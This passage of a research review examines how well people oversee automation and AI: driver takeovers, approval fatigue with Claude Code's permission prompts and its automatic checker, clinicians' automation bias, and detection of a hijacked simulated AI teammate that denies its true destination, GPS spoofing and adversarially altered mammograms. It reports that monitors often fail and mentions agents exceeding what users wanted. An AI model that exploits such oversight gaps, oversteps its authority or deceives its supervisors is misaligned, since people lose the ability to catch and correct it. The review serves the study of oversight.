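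When the automation missed a conflict, students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve it than students who had only highlighting, but the two groups resolved about the same share of these conflicts. The highlighting group judged conflicts themselves throughout, so they had more practice and perhaps a better understanding of the traffic. They also flagged more pairs that would have passed safely. Because the automation missed one conflict in five, the experiment is better evidence about recovering from failures than about noticing rare ones.

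The students also rated their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. When someone's workload was one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving the next missed conflict were lower by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.4. Higher trust went with better performance, with odds higher by a factor of 1.36. If trust simply made people complacent, their performance would have been worse. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that trust may have risen as students got better at predicting what the automation would do. The experiment did not replicate the group's earlier finding that rising trust was linked to slower responses. For now, a supervisor's trust ratings are a poor basis for deciding when they need help.

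### Searching for threats after a night without sleep

Smith and colleagues studied fatigue in 36 military personnel who had trained to search sonar images of the seabed for threats. The participants stayed awake for just over 24 hours and did four simulated searches, the last two at about 12:30 and 7 a.m. In three of the four searches, an automated system circled possible targets, but it missed some targets and circled some harmless objects.

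Tiredness did not reduce the share of targets participants found with the system's help, which was 79% when they were rested, 80.5% after midnight and 78.3% the next morning. They accepted 27% of the system's wrong cues when rested and 23% at the end, so there was no clear sign of growing over-reliance. They also worked faster, taking 103 minutes when rested and 73 in the final search.

Their confidence, however, became a worse guide to whether they were right. On a measure where 0.5 means confidence is uninformative and 1 means it separates right from wrong detections perfectly, the average fell from 0.75 to 0.70. Mainly, people became more confident in their false alarms. In real missions, confidence ratings help the navy decide what to send to investigate, so a tired operator could find as many threats but give worse information about which ones to pursue.

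Something other than the cues may have kept performance steady. Nobody searched without them while tired, and rested people found about as many targets without them (78.7%). Practice may also have hidden some of the effect of fatigue, since the tired sessions always came last. Each search contained five targets of the main type and five of other types, whereas operators on real missions may examine an entire dataset without finding any. The experiment therefore didn't test tired people searching for targets that are almost never present, which should be the hardest combination.

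### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

An air traffic controller may have 12 seconds to spare, but a car travelling at 100 km/h covers about 330 metres in that time. Driving researchers therefore closely study takeover time, the delay before a driver resumes control after a warning or a visible hazard. They also study whether drivers keep watching the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies disagree about how partial automation affects workload and how often drivers look away.

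*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) showed that watching the road does not ensure that drivers intervene when they must. In three experiments on a Volvo test track, 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to intervene to avoid hitting it.

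Reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and Victor and colleagues had also told them about the system's limitations and their duty to supervise it. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. The researchers concluded that these drivers had not understood that they needed to act. Takeover time measured by hand and eye position would have been zero for these drivers, so it would not have revealed the problem.

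The drivers had just spent half an hour learning that the car handled the driving, and the obstacle was the first evidence that it might not. Some of the crashes could have other explanations. A driver might reasonably decide that a garbage bag isn't worth swerving for, and people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them get hurt. But the problem seems to have begun before the obstacle appeared. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) examined the complete drives of 54 of the drivers and identified three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that were associated with crashing.

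### Approving an AI agent's actions

People who use AI coding agents face a similar monitoring task. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says users accepted 93% of these requests, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%.

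An approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are dangerous. A perfectly vigilant user would reject those 30 and approve 97%. Someone who rejected 30 at random without reading any would also approve 97%, but would catch only about one of the dangerous ones. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, which suggests they examine plans more closely. But more plans may deserve rejection, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

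The rate also leaves out requests that users have chosen not to see. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in over 40%. People who work with an AI teammate this way have to notice problems without a prompt.

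Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but interruptions would probably rise even if people paid no more attention, because users who switch to automatic approval can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission and have to interrupt it instead. Many interruptions had little to do with danger. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from newer users from the start.

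To measure vigilance, researchers need to know which actions were dangerous. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid professional testers used Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

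Careful people adjusting sensibly to a low base rate could produce the same fall. An ideal observer with a d′ of 2 who weighs misses and false alarms equally would catch 17% of dangerous commands if one in 50 were dangerous, and 5% if one in 200 were. Testers who had seen dozens of harmless requests had some reason to lower their estimate of how common dangerous ones were. But a clearly dangerous command should be easier to recognise than a d′ of 2 implies. With a d′ of 4, the observer would catch about 85% and 75% at those two rates, so it is more likely that most testers were not really reading the requests.

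The results may not apply directly to ordinary use. The testers had no code of their own to lose, which could make them less careful, but knowing they were being evaluated could have the opposite effect. People who approve requests without reading them get through more, so some of the fall over a session may come from careless testers making up more of those who reached 50 requests, rather than from growing fatigue. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so their d′ is unknown.

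Anthropic ran the study to compare human approval with auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%), and the testers rejected only six of the 116 it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than those it blocked (about 15%).

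Attentive reviewers might catch some of what the automatic check misses. In Anthropic's earlier post, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The post says that switching to the automatic check is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. Both posts still recommend human review when the agent is changing critical infrastructure.

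## Noticing advice that is wrong but plausible

A tester who read the dangerous commands had a good chance of recognising them. Reading is not enough when a wrong recommendation looks like a correct one, such as a mistaken diagnosis that fits most of the symptoms. To catch that kind of error, a person needs a judgement that the AI has not influenced, enough knowledge for that judgement to conflict with the advice, and a reason to act on the conflict instead of deferring to the AI.

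To reject wrong advice, a person must form an independent view, know enough for that view to contradict the AI, and act on the contradiction. If, for example, a doctor does the first in 80% of the cases where the AI is wrong, the second in 70% of those, and the third in 60% of those, the doctor will reject only about 34% of the wrong recommendations (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6). Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors wrong advice about cases with known diagnoses without putting a patient at risk.

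### Mammograms with the wrong category

*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestion was right for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the system credibility, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The table shows how often radiologists chose the right category.

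| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong | d′ (calculated minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 0.0 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.2 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.8 |

The d′ values are based on the assumption that every mistake after a wrong suggestion came from following it. On that assumption, inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions as readily as right ones. Very experienced radiologists did about as well as the others when the suggestion was right and were better at telling when it was wrong, so they weren't simply more sceptical of the AI. They still misjudged more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

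Sánchez notes that the AI's error rate was far higher than in clinical use and that the readings had no consequences for patients, so the experiment can't show how much harm wrong suggestions do in routine screening. More wrong suggestions lead to more mistakes, but they don't necessarily make people follow a larger share of them. People tend to miss a larger share of rare failures than of common ones, so a radiologist whose AI is almost always right might be even less likely to catch an error.

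An AI that sometimes misleads radiologists can still help them on average. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants, also covered in Sánchez's review, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

### Wrong diagnoses from language models

Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in a 2025 randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers put serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

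Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The first group's preferred diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered reasoning scores by an average of about 28 points in the other three. The course clearly did not fully protect doctors from flawed advice, but as Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so we can't tell whether the course helped.

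The time limit allowed an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than the seconds available in many emergencies. Both groups had the same limit, so the trial doesn't show whether the limit made wrong advice more harmful. A 2026 follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, again put errors in three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. But all 72 doctors received the flawed advice because the trial was testing a remedy, so it provides no new estimate of the harm.

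Errors that researchers write may be easier or harder to spot than those a model makes. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4's own mistakes in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4's advice in one of three formats.

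| Format of advice | GPT-4 wrong | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 25% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five diagnoses | 35% (first choice) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, but radiologists given almost no explanation rejected wrong diagnoses about as often. The table therefore gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. The step-by-step advice was also right more often than the other formats. Its advantage disappeared in cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this comparison left out cases where the AI's help made a larger difference.

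When the AI gave a ranked list and its first answer was wrong, radiologists usually still gave that answer. This is the more worrying result, because a list of alternatives should remind a doctor that the first answer may be wrong. Some radiologists would probably have made the same mistake without the AI, and the advice in different formats was not always wrong on the same cases, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Spitzer and colleagues varied the format of the advice but not the time available.

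People can also perform worse with wrong AI advice than with no AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study in which 223 health professionals were significantly less accurate when they received incorrect recommendations than when they worked unaided.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that diagnosed skin conditions. In both groups, wrong advice led to worse results when people saw it before making their own judgement. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

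The absence of an AI warning also influences people. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Readers caught a median of 39% of the cancers that the AI missed, compared with 71% when they worked unaided. They seem to have taken an unmarked image as a sign that there was nothing to find. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but its result is worrying because readers have no mark to question and can catch an omission only by searching as carefully as they would have without the AI.

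People may also lose the habit of forming their own view. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises Spatola's own experiments on different ways for an AI to assist people. Assistance designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time than assistance that supported people's own thinking. When the AI later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

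If the errors were obvious, people probably missed them because they had stopped examining the answers, not because they lacked knowledge. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes, error rates or time limits, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or how long it took to develop. He argues that scarce time and productivity targets encourage the same habit at work, which is plausible, but he doesn't say in his summary that the experiments tested this.

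### How far expertise protects people

Experts can notice wrong advice when it conflicts with what they know. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, a language model's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady despite wrong advice. This comparison isn't entirely fair because, according to MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians had the harder job of listing possible diagnoses. Medical students, who did the same task as the physicians, are a better comparison, and they deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did.

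Two smaller imaging studies found the same pattern. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI, which marked harmless features on some scans as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable 63.3% of the time without the AI but only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers did so 63.3% of the time in both cases. Each group made only 30 such ratings, so the very experienced readers may be less immune to the AI's errors than they appear.

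*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* compared radiologists at different stages of training. Misleading estimates nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage trainees on malignant breast cases, while advanced trainees remained about as accurate as before. The advanced trainees had completed a rotation in breast imaging, so practice at this particular task may have protected them, rather than general medical experience. That would help explain why the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' study, who faced a range of written cases, were still misled.

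A stubborn person will also resist wrong advice, so resisting it does not prove expertise. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 doctors scored a median of 74% on difficult cases without GPT-4 and 76% with it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test this.

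Using AI may also gradually weaken the skills that help experts catch its errors. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez treats this as an early signal, because the study covered only three months before the change and three months after, and the mix of patients could have changed.

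### Giving way to apparent evidence

Some doctors abandon a correct answer after seeing that an AI disagrees. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, observed this among 46 doctors who each answered 16 dermatology questions. The doctors first answered each question alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, an AI system that cites medical texts, and judged whether each cited passage supported it. After that, they could change their own answer. The session took an estimated 20 to 30 minutes, and Chanda and colleagues describe no time limit.

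CORA raised doctors' accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%, but in 48 cases the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong. These doctors had made an independent judgement and could see that CORA's answer differed from theirs. They kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported CORA's, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did.

Doctors who thought a citation supported CORA's answer switched to that answer nearly as often when it was wrong as when it was right. Those who had started out wrong adopted its right answer 77% of the time, and those who had started out right abandoned their answer for its wrong one 65% of the time, though the second figure comes from very few cases. The citations may not have caused the change, because doctors judged them after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been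 less critical of the evidence.

It was reasonable to take citations seriously. Three doctors rated each of 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw a supporting citation, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But a passage can be about the right disease without supporting the diagnosis. Checking for that support takes more care than noticing that a source exists, and someone with only seconds to decide may only notice the source.

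Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The law may not give doctors a clear reason to resist advice, since they may be liable for a misdiagnosis if they follow a wrong recommendation and for disregarding available information if they reject a correct one.

The incentive to look for errors also weakens as an AI improves. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that more reliable AI can make it more expensive to motivate people to oversee it. The cost-of-checking rule shows why in the case of a hospital that rewards reviewers only for the errors they catch. If 5% of outputs are wrong and a three-minute check catches 60% of errors, checking is worth a reviewer's time when the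 reward for each caught error is worth at least 100 minutes. If 0.1% are wrong, the reward must be worth at least 5,000 minutes.

### Why a slow decline is hard to see

Suppose an AI's reliability drops overnight from 95% to 70%. A reviewer who compares the 100 cases before the drop with the 100 after it will find about 5 errors in the first set and about 30 in the second. Chance typically shifts that difference by only about 5 errors, so the change is easy to see.

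If the same decline happens gradually, at 2.5 percentage points per 100 cases, each batch of 100 will contain on average only 2.5 more errors than the last. Chance typically shifts the difference by three to six errors, which is enough to hide the trend. The reviewer can see the decline by comparing new cases with the original record, because once reliability has fallen to 82.5%, a batch will contain about 17 or 18 errors instead of 5. This comparison is possible only if somebody has kept the original record and knows which recent outputs were wrong.

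*Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a real decline of this kind. A model that predicted acute kidney injury produced more false positives as the condition became less common. Suppose an unchanged model catches 80% of patients who will develop the condition and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If the share of patients who develop it falls from 10% to 5%, the share of correct alerts will fall from 47% to 30%. A doctor would see the same kind of alert and would have to follow many patients to notice the difference.

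Challen and colleagues describe what happened to the model but not whether doctors noticed. Experiments on how well people detect a slow decline seem to be lacking, so the claim that a slow decline is harder to notice than a sudden failure rests mainly on the statistics.

### When colleagues use the same AI

Doctors often ask a colleague for a second opinion, which is most useful when the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. A shared AI makes their mistakes coincide. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases, and each of two doctors is wrong 60% of the time when the AI is wrong and 4% of the time when it is right. Each doctor's overall error rate is

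0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.04 = 9.6%

If they made their mistakes independently, both would be wrong in 0.096² = 0.9% of cases. With the shared AI, both are wrong in

0.10 × 0.60² + 0.90 × 0.04² = 3.7%

of cases, about four times as many, even though neither doctor is any less accurate. If there are only two possible answers, the chance that the doctors are wrong when they agree rises from 1.1% to 4.2%.

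Asking more colleagues helps much less than it seems to. Five doctors with independent errors would all be wrong about once in 120,000 cases, but five who used this AI would all be wrong about once in 130. They would also tend to give the same wrong answer, the AI's, and their agreement would make it look more credible. These figures are illustrative and assume that the doctors share only the AI. Real colleagues often have similar training and see the same scan, so their errors already overlap somewhat.

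A fault can spread widely before anyone recognises it. The software company Epic supplied a sepsis model to hundreds of American hospitals, which, according to Sánchez, adopted it before any independent evaluation. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw its alerts one patient at a time and couldn't judge its overall performance. The model may have performed poorly from the start rather than declining gradually.

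A second algorithm in Sánchez's review made errors that were even harder for users to see. It selected patients for extra care, using past health spending to measure how ill they were. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it systematically underestimated Black patients' needs. The algorithm did what its designers had trained it to do, so its scores looked normal. Colleagues who compared their lists would have found them consistent, because the lists were all based on the same mistaken measure of illness.

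## Detecting hijacked vehicles and falsified inputs

Biased scores and gradual declines leave traces in an AI's record, but an attacker can avoid leaving any until a crucial output. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, ten of them crucial. A random fault that corrupts one output in 100 will cause about ten errors, nearly all in routine outputs, where they do little harm and give people a reason to be suspicious. An attacker who corrupts only one output will pick a crucial one, without any earlier errors to raise suspicion.

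An attacker can also make the false output look normal, so people need something else to compare it with. Security researchers have rarely studied whether people make that comparison. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, screened 9,275 papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead an AI, and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. Their partly automated search may have missed some. Researchers have also studied attacks timed to exploit or damage people's trust in an AI.

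### A hijacked teammate

The most direct evidence on hijacked teammates comes from three experiments at Arizona State University, summarised in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019). Teams of three operated a simulated reconnaissance aircraft and communicated by text chat. A navigator planned the route, a pilot flew the aircraft and a photographer took pictures of targets.

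In the first experiment, all 20 teams had an ordinary participant as their pilot, but the researchers told half of them that the pilot was a synthetic agent. Those teams liked the pilot more and gave it more suggestions, but they planned less and photographed targets less efficiently. In the second experiment, ten teams had a real software agent as their pilot, ten had an ordinary participant and ten had an experimenter who asked for information at the right moments. Teams with the software agent overcame unexpected problems about as well as teams with an ordinary participant, but both did worse than teams with the experimenter. Prompting people to share information seems to have helped more than simply having a human pilot.

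The third experiment introduced the hijack. *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues) describes 22 teams that each flew ten 40-minute missions on two days, one or two weeks apart. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* reports 20 teams. The two participants in each team believed the pilot was a synthetic agent, but the pilot was a trained experimenter in another room who used a restricted vocabulary.

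From the second mission on, each mission included a display failure and an episode in which the agent misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate the team's needs. Teams had about 400 seconds to overcome each problem. In the last ten minutes of the final mission, the hijacked agent flew towards enemy territory while denying that this was its destination. For the team to succeed, the navigator or photographer had to notice and report the agent's behavior.

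| Problem | Times each team faced it | Share overcome |
|---|---|---|
| Display failure | 9 | 65% |
| Abnormal agent behaviour | 9 | 64% |
| Hijacked agent | 1 | 41% |

Nine of the 22 teams caught the hijack. With so few attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 61%. The comparison with the other problems in the table is also uncertain, because the hijack happened only in the final mission, which had the highest workload. As the missions went on, teams overcame more display failures but fewer episodes of abnormal agent behaviour, so their success rate with abnormal behaviour was probably below 64% by the final mission. Some of the hijack's apparent difficulty may therefore be due to its timing.

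In other ways, the test was easier than a real attack. During training, the experimenters had shown the navigator the exact waypoint and said to raise the alarm if the aircraft headed there. The navigator only had to recognise a known danger and trust the aircraft's course over the agent's denial. More than half the teams still failed, although they had minutes to act. The experiment doesn't show how often teams would have reported a hijack when there wasn't one, so it can't show how well they could tell a hijack from normal flight.

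### Communication and trust in the aircraft teams

Teams had more trouble handling abnormal behaviour by the agent than a display failure, although they eventually overcame both about equally often. In *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Demir, McNeese and colleagues found that teams made better progress towards their targets during display failures. Demir and colleagues suggest that a failed display is more obvious, that people took longer to identify the agent's odd behaviour, and that they may have trusted the agent too much and themselves too little. The study did not test these explanations separately, but all would apply at least as strongly to a hijacked agent that reports a false destination.

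*The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams* compares two teams in the final mission. One team overcame every problem, including the hijack, and all its members communicated more often during each one. The other team communicated more during the display failure and overcame it, but its navigator sent no messages during the agent's abnormal behaviour, and its photographer may not have noticed the hijack. The researchers picked these teams as illustrations, and a team that has noticed a problem has more to talk about, so the contrast doesn't prove that communicating more helps people catch a hijack.

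The researchers also measured how repetitive each team's communication was. They recorded whether each member sent a message in each minute, then calculated how much of the pattern consisted of repeated sequences, from 0% (none) to 100% (perfect repetition). In the second experiment, teams with the software agent communicated rigidly, teams with an ordinary participant communicated erratically, and the more successful teams with the experimenter fell in between. In the third, more flexible teams overcame more failures. The two example teams had close scores, 48% for the successful team and 54% for the other.

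Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021) report in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that, to recover from abnormal agent behaviour or the hijack, the humans had to keep giving the agent correct information. Repeating a correction can also help tell a confused agent from a hijacked one. Suppose a confused agent ignores a clear correction one time in five, independently each time, and a hijacked agent always ignores it. Two ignored corrections then make the odds of a hijack 25 times as high. Odds of one to 100 would become one to four, high enough to justify raising the alarm when the aircraft is heading for enemy territory.

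People may be less inclined to do this when things go wrong. Bhatti, Demir and colleagues used the same simulator in *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* and found that under degraded conditions, people trusted each other more and volunteered more information to each other, while trust and volunteered information both decreased between people and the AI teammate. Checking with another human is a sensible defence against a hijacked agent, but someone who stops talking to the agent loses the chance to test it.

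The evidence on trust itself is harder to interpret. McNeese and colleagues sorted 20 of the teams into low, medium and high performers, partly by how many failures they had overcome. People in low-performing teams trusted their human teammate less than those in high-performing teams did. Trust in the agent followed a less consistent pattern. Willingness to admit mistakes to the agent, measured on a five-point scale, averaged 3.31 in low-performing teams, 4.35 in medium ones and 3.79 in high ones. Only the difference between low and medium was statistically significant.

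Average trust in the agent fell from 4.09 after the fourth mission to 3.54 after the tenth. The second questionnaire came after the hijack, so lower trust could be either a cause or a result of catching it. Demir and colleagues (2021) cite an analysis by Grimm and others in which trust in the agent fell in high-performing teams but stayed roughly constant in low-performing ones, as one would expect if better teams noticed more of the agent's failures. Demir and colleagues also found that trust in the agent was linked only to recovery from its abnormal behaviour, but they left the hijack out of that analysis because it happened only once. Nobody has shown from these experiments that a particular level of trust helps people catch a hijack.

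### Comparing a drone's camera with its map

GPS spoofing uses false satellite signals to make a vehicle miscalculate its position. A drone's operator may then see a plausible but wrong position on the map. Zhu, Elfar and colleagues (2018), in *Human augmentation of UAV cyber-attack detection*, tested whether operators could detect the attack by comparing the map with the view from the drone's camera, which the attack did not affect.

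Thirty-six people each completed two 18-minute sessions, one with three drones and six possible attacks and the other with six drones and nine possible attacks. They also had to steer around hazards and count road intersections in the camera images. They received an alert when a drone might be under attack, 10 to 20 seconds after any real attack began. Seven of the 15 alerts each person saw were false. After each alert, they had to decide whether to override the drone and send it home before it left the map or the session ended.

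Participants correctly identified 78% of the real attacks and 84% of the false alarms. If overriding a drone after a false alarm counts as a mistake, these rates give a d′ of about 1.8, so people were fairly good at telling the two apart without special training. They got more than 80% of the alerts right in 47 of the 72 sessions. Twelve people lost at least one drone. Zhu and colleagues describe them as 17% of participants, but 12 out of 36 is 33%, and the 17% appears to be a share of the sessions.

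Having more drones to manage did not significantly reduce the share of alerts people judged correctly, but it raised average hazard damage from 9.6 to 31.4 points. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of drones, but damage per drone also rose, from 3.2 to 5.2. Participants seem to have kept checking for attacks at the expense of steering. Other work may still have interfered with judging attacks, since participants who spent more time on the counting task were somewhat less accurate at it (r = −0.28).

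People who took longer to judge the alerts got fewer of them right (r = −0.38). Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that early detection is better. It could equally mean that some attacks were harder to recognise and so took longer, or that less skilled people were slower and less accurate, so the result doesn't show that a deadline would have helped. People with more video game experience did better. Distinctive road patterns were the most useful landmarks. Decisions based on them were right 86% of the time, compared with about 80% for coastlines and distinctive buildings.

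*Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* (Zhu, Cummings and colleagues, 2019), a later analysis of operators' behaviour, identified two main strategies for detecting attacks but found no significant difference in how often they led to correct detection. Having the camera view may have mattered more than exactly how people used it.

The alert made the task much easier by telling operators which drone to check and when. The researchers deliberately did not test whether people would notice an attack on their own. Just over half of the alerts were real. If only one in 20 had been real and operators had judged them equally well, about four in five of the drones they sent home would have been working normally.

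### Pilots who get no warning

People can notice that something is wrong without knowing that it is an attack. In *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025) gave 30 student pilots three simulated flights with false navigation or speed readings and no alarm. The pilots took an average of 46.7 seconds to respond, during which an aircraft flying at 110 knots covers about 2.6 km. Beginners took 52.3 seconds and the most advanced group took 42.0.

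All the pilots seem to have assumed at first that an instrument had failed. This was a reasonable guess, particularly on the two flights with false airspeed readings, since a light aircraft normally measures airspeed from air pressure, not GPS. The more experienced pilots were less likely to be misled or lose control, and more likely to radio for help when unsure.

A wrong diagnosis does little harm if the pilot still switches to a reliable instrument. It does more harm if they assume only one reading is wrong and keep trusting others that the attacker has also changed. Some pilots in the experiment made things worse by responding to the wrong problem, for example by diving steeply to regain speed they had never lost.

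On every flight, pilots could check the false readings against correct information. On the first, a map on a second screen still showed the aircraft's real position and path. On the others, pilots could compare the false speed with a separate airspeed instrument or the engine readings. But they spent an average of 70.7% of their viewing time on the group of displays that included the false readings. Those who looked at these displays more tended to take longer to detect the anomaly, though the correlation was weak (r = 0.19). An observer also had to estimate where pilots were looking, without eye-tracking equipment.

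Professional pilots did well in a simulated landing with false guidance. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), 30 airline pilots followed a signal that kept them too high and led them towards the far end of the runway. Twenty-six broke off the approach, at an average height of 930 feet, with just over a minute left before touchdown. The other four landed using what they could see. Lights beside the runway, which did not depend on the false signal, show pilots whether they are too high or too low.

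The researchers had expected pilots to follow the guidance until they came out of the cloud at around 1,000 feet and could check their height against the lights. The average height at which pilots broke off the approach fits that expectation. Several pilots said the attack would be harder to deal with in worse weather. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, although not which attacks to expect or when, so they may have been more suspicious than on an ordinary flight.

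Detecting an attack did not always leave the pilots safer. On another flight, they received repeated false warnings of an approaching aircraft. Twenty-six of the 30 reduced the collision-avoidance system's alerts so that it no longer gave instructions to climb or descend, and 11 of these later switched it to standby. On average, pilots reduced the alerts after four or five false instructions. When pilots received false warnings that the ground was too close, 12 eventually switched off the ground-warning system.

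Turning a warning system down or off leaves the pilot less protected if a real danger appears. A pilot who recognises the manipulation must also decide how much of the system to stop using. In the landing experiment, eight pilots kept using the part of the guidance that still worked and discarded only the false vertical signal. Many others switched to a different method, which was safer if they couldn't tell what had failed.

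### Altered medical images

A radiologist who sees only one image cannot check it against a second source. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, altered mammograms to add or remove signs of cancer. The AI had classified 363 of the original images correctly. After the changes, it misdiagnosed 251 of them (69.1%), including 42 of the 44 that had originally shown cancer.

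Five breast-imaging radiologists then judged whether images were real, starting with a set of 436, half of them altered. Next, they studied 100 examples that showed the original image, the altered version and the difference between them, and judged a new set of 440 real and altered images. The table gives the share of correct judgements before and after this training.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images | Real images | All images |
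|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% → 30% | 94% → 85% | 61% → 58% |
| 13 years | 51% → 65% | 65% → 49% | 58% → 57% |
| 12 years | 35% → 51% | 100% → 97% | 67% → 75% |
| 7 years | 71% → 70% | 94% → 95% | 82% → 82% |
| Under 1 year | 44% → 27% | 61% → 65% | 53% → 46% |

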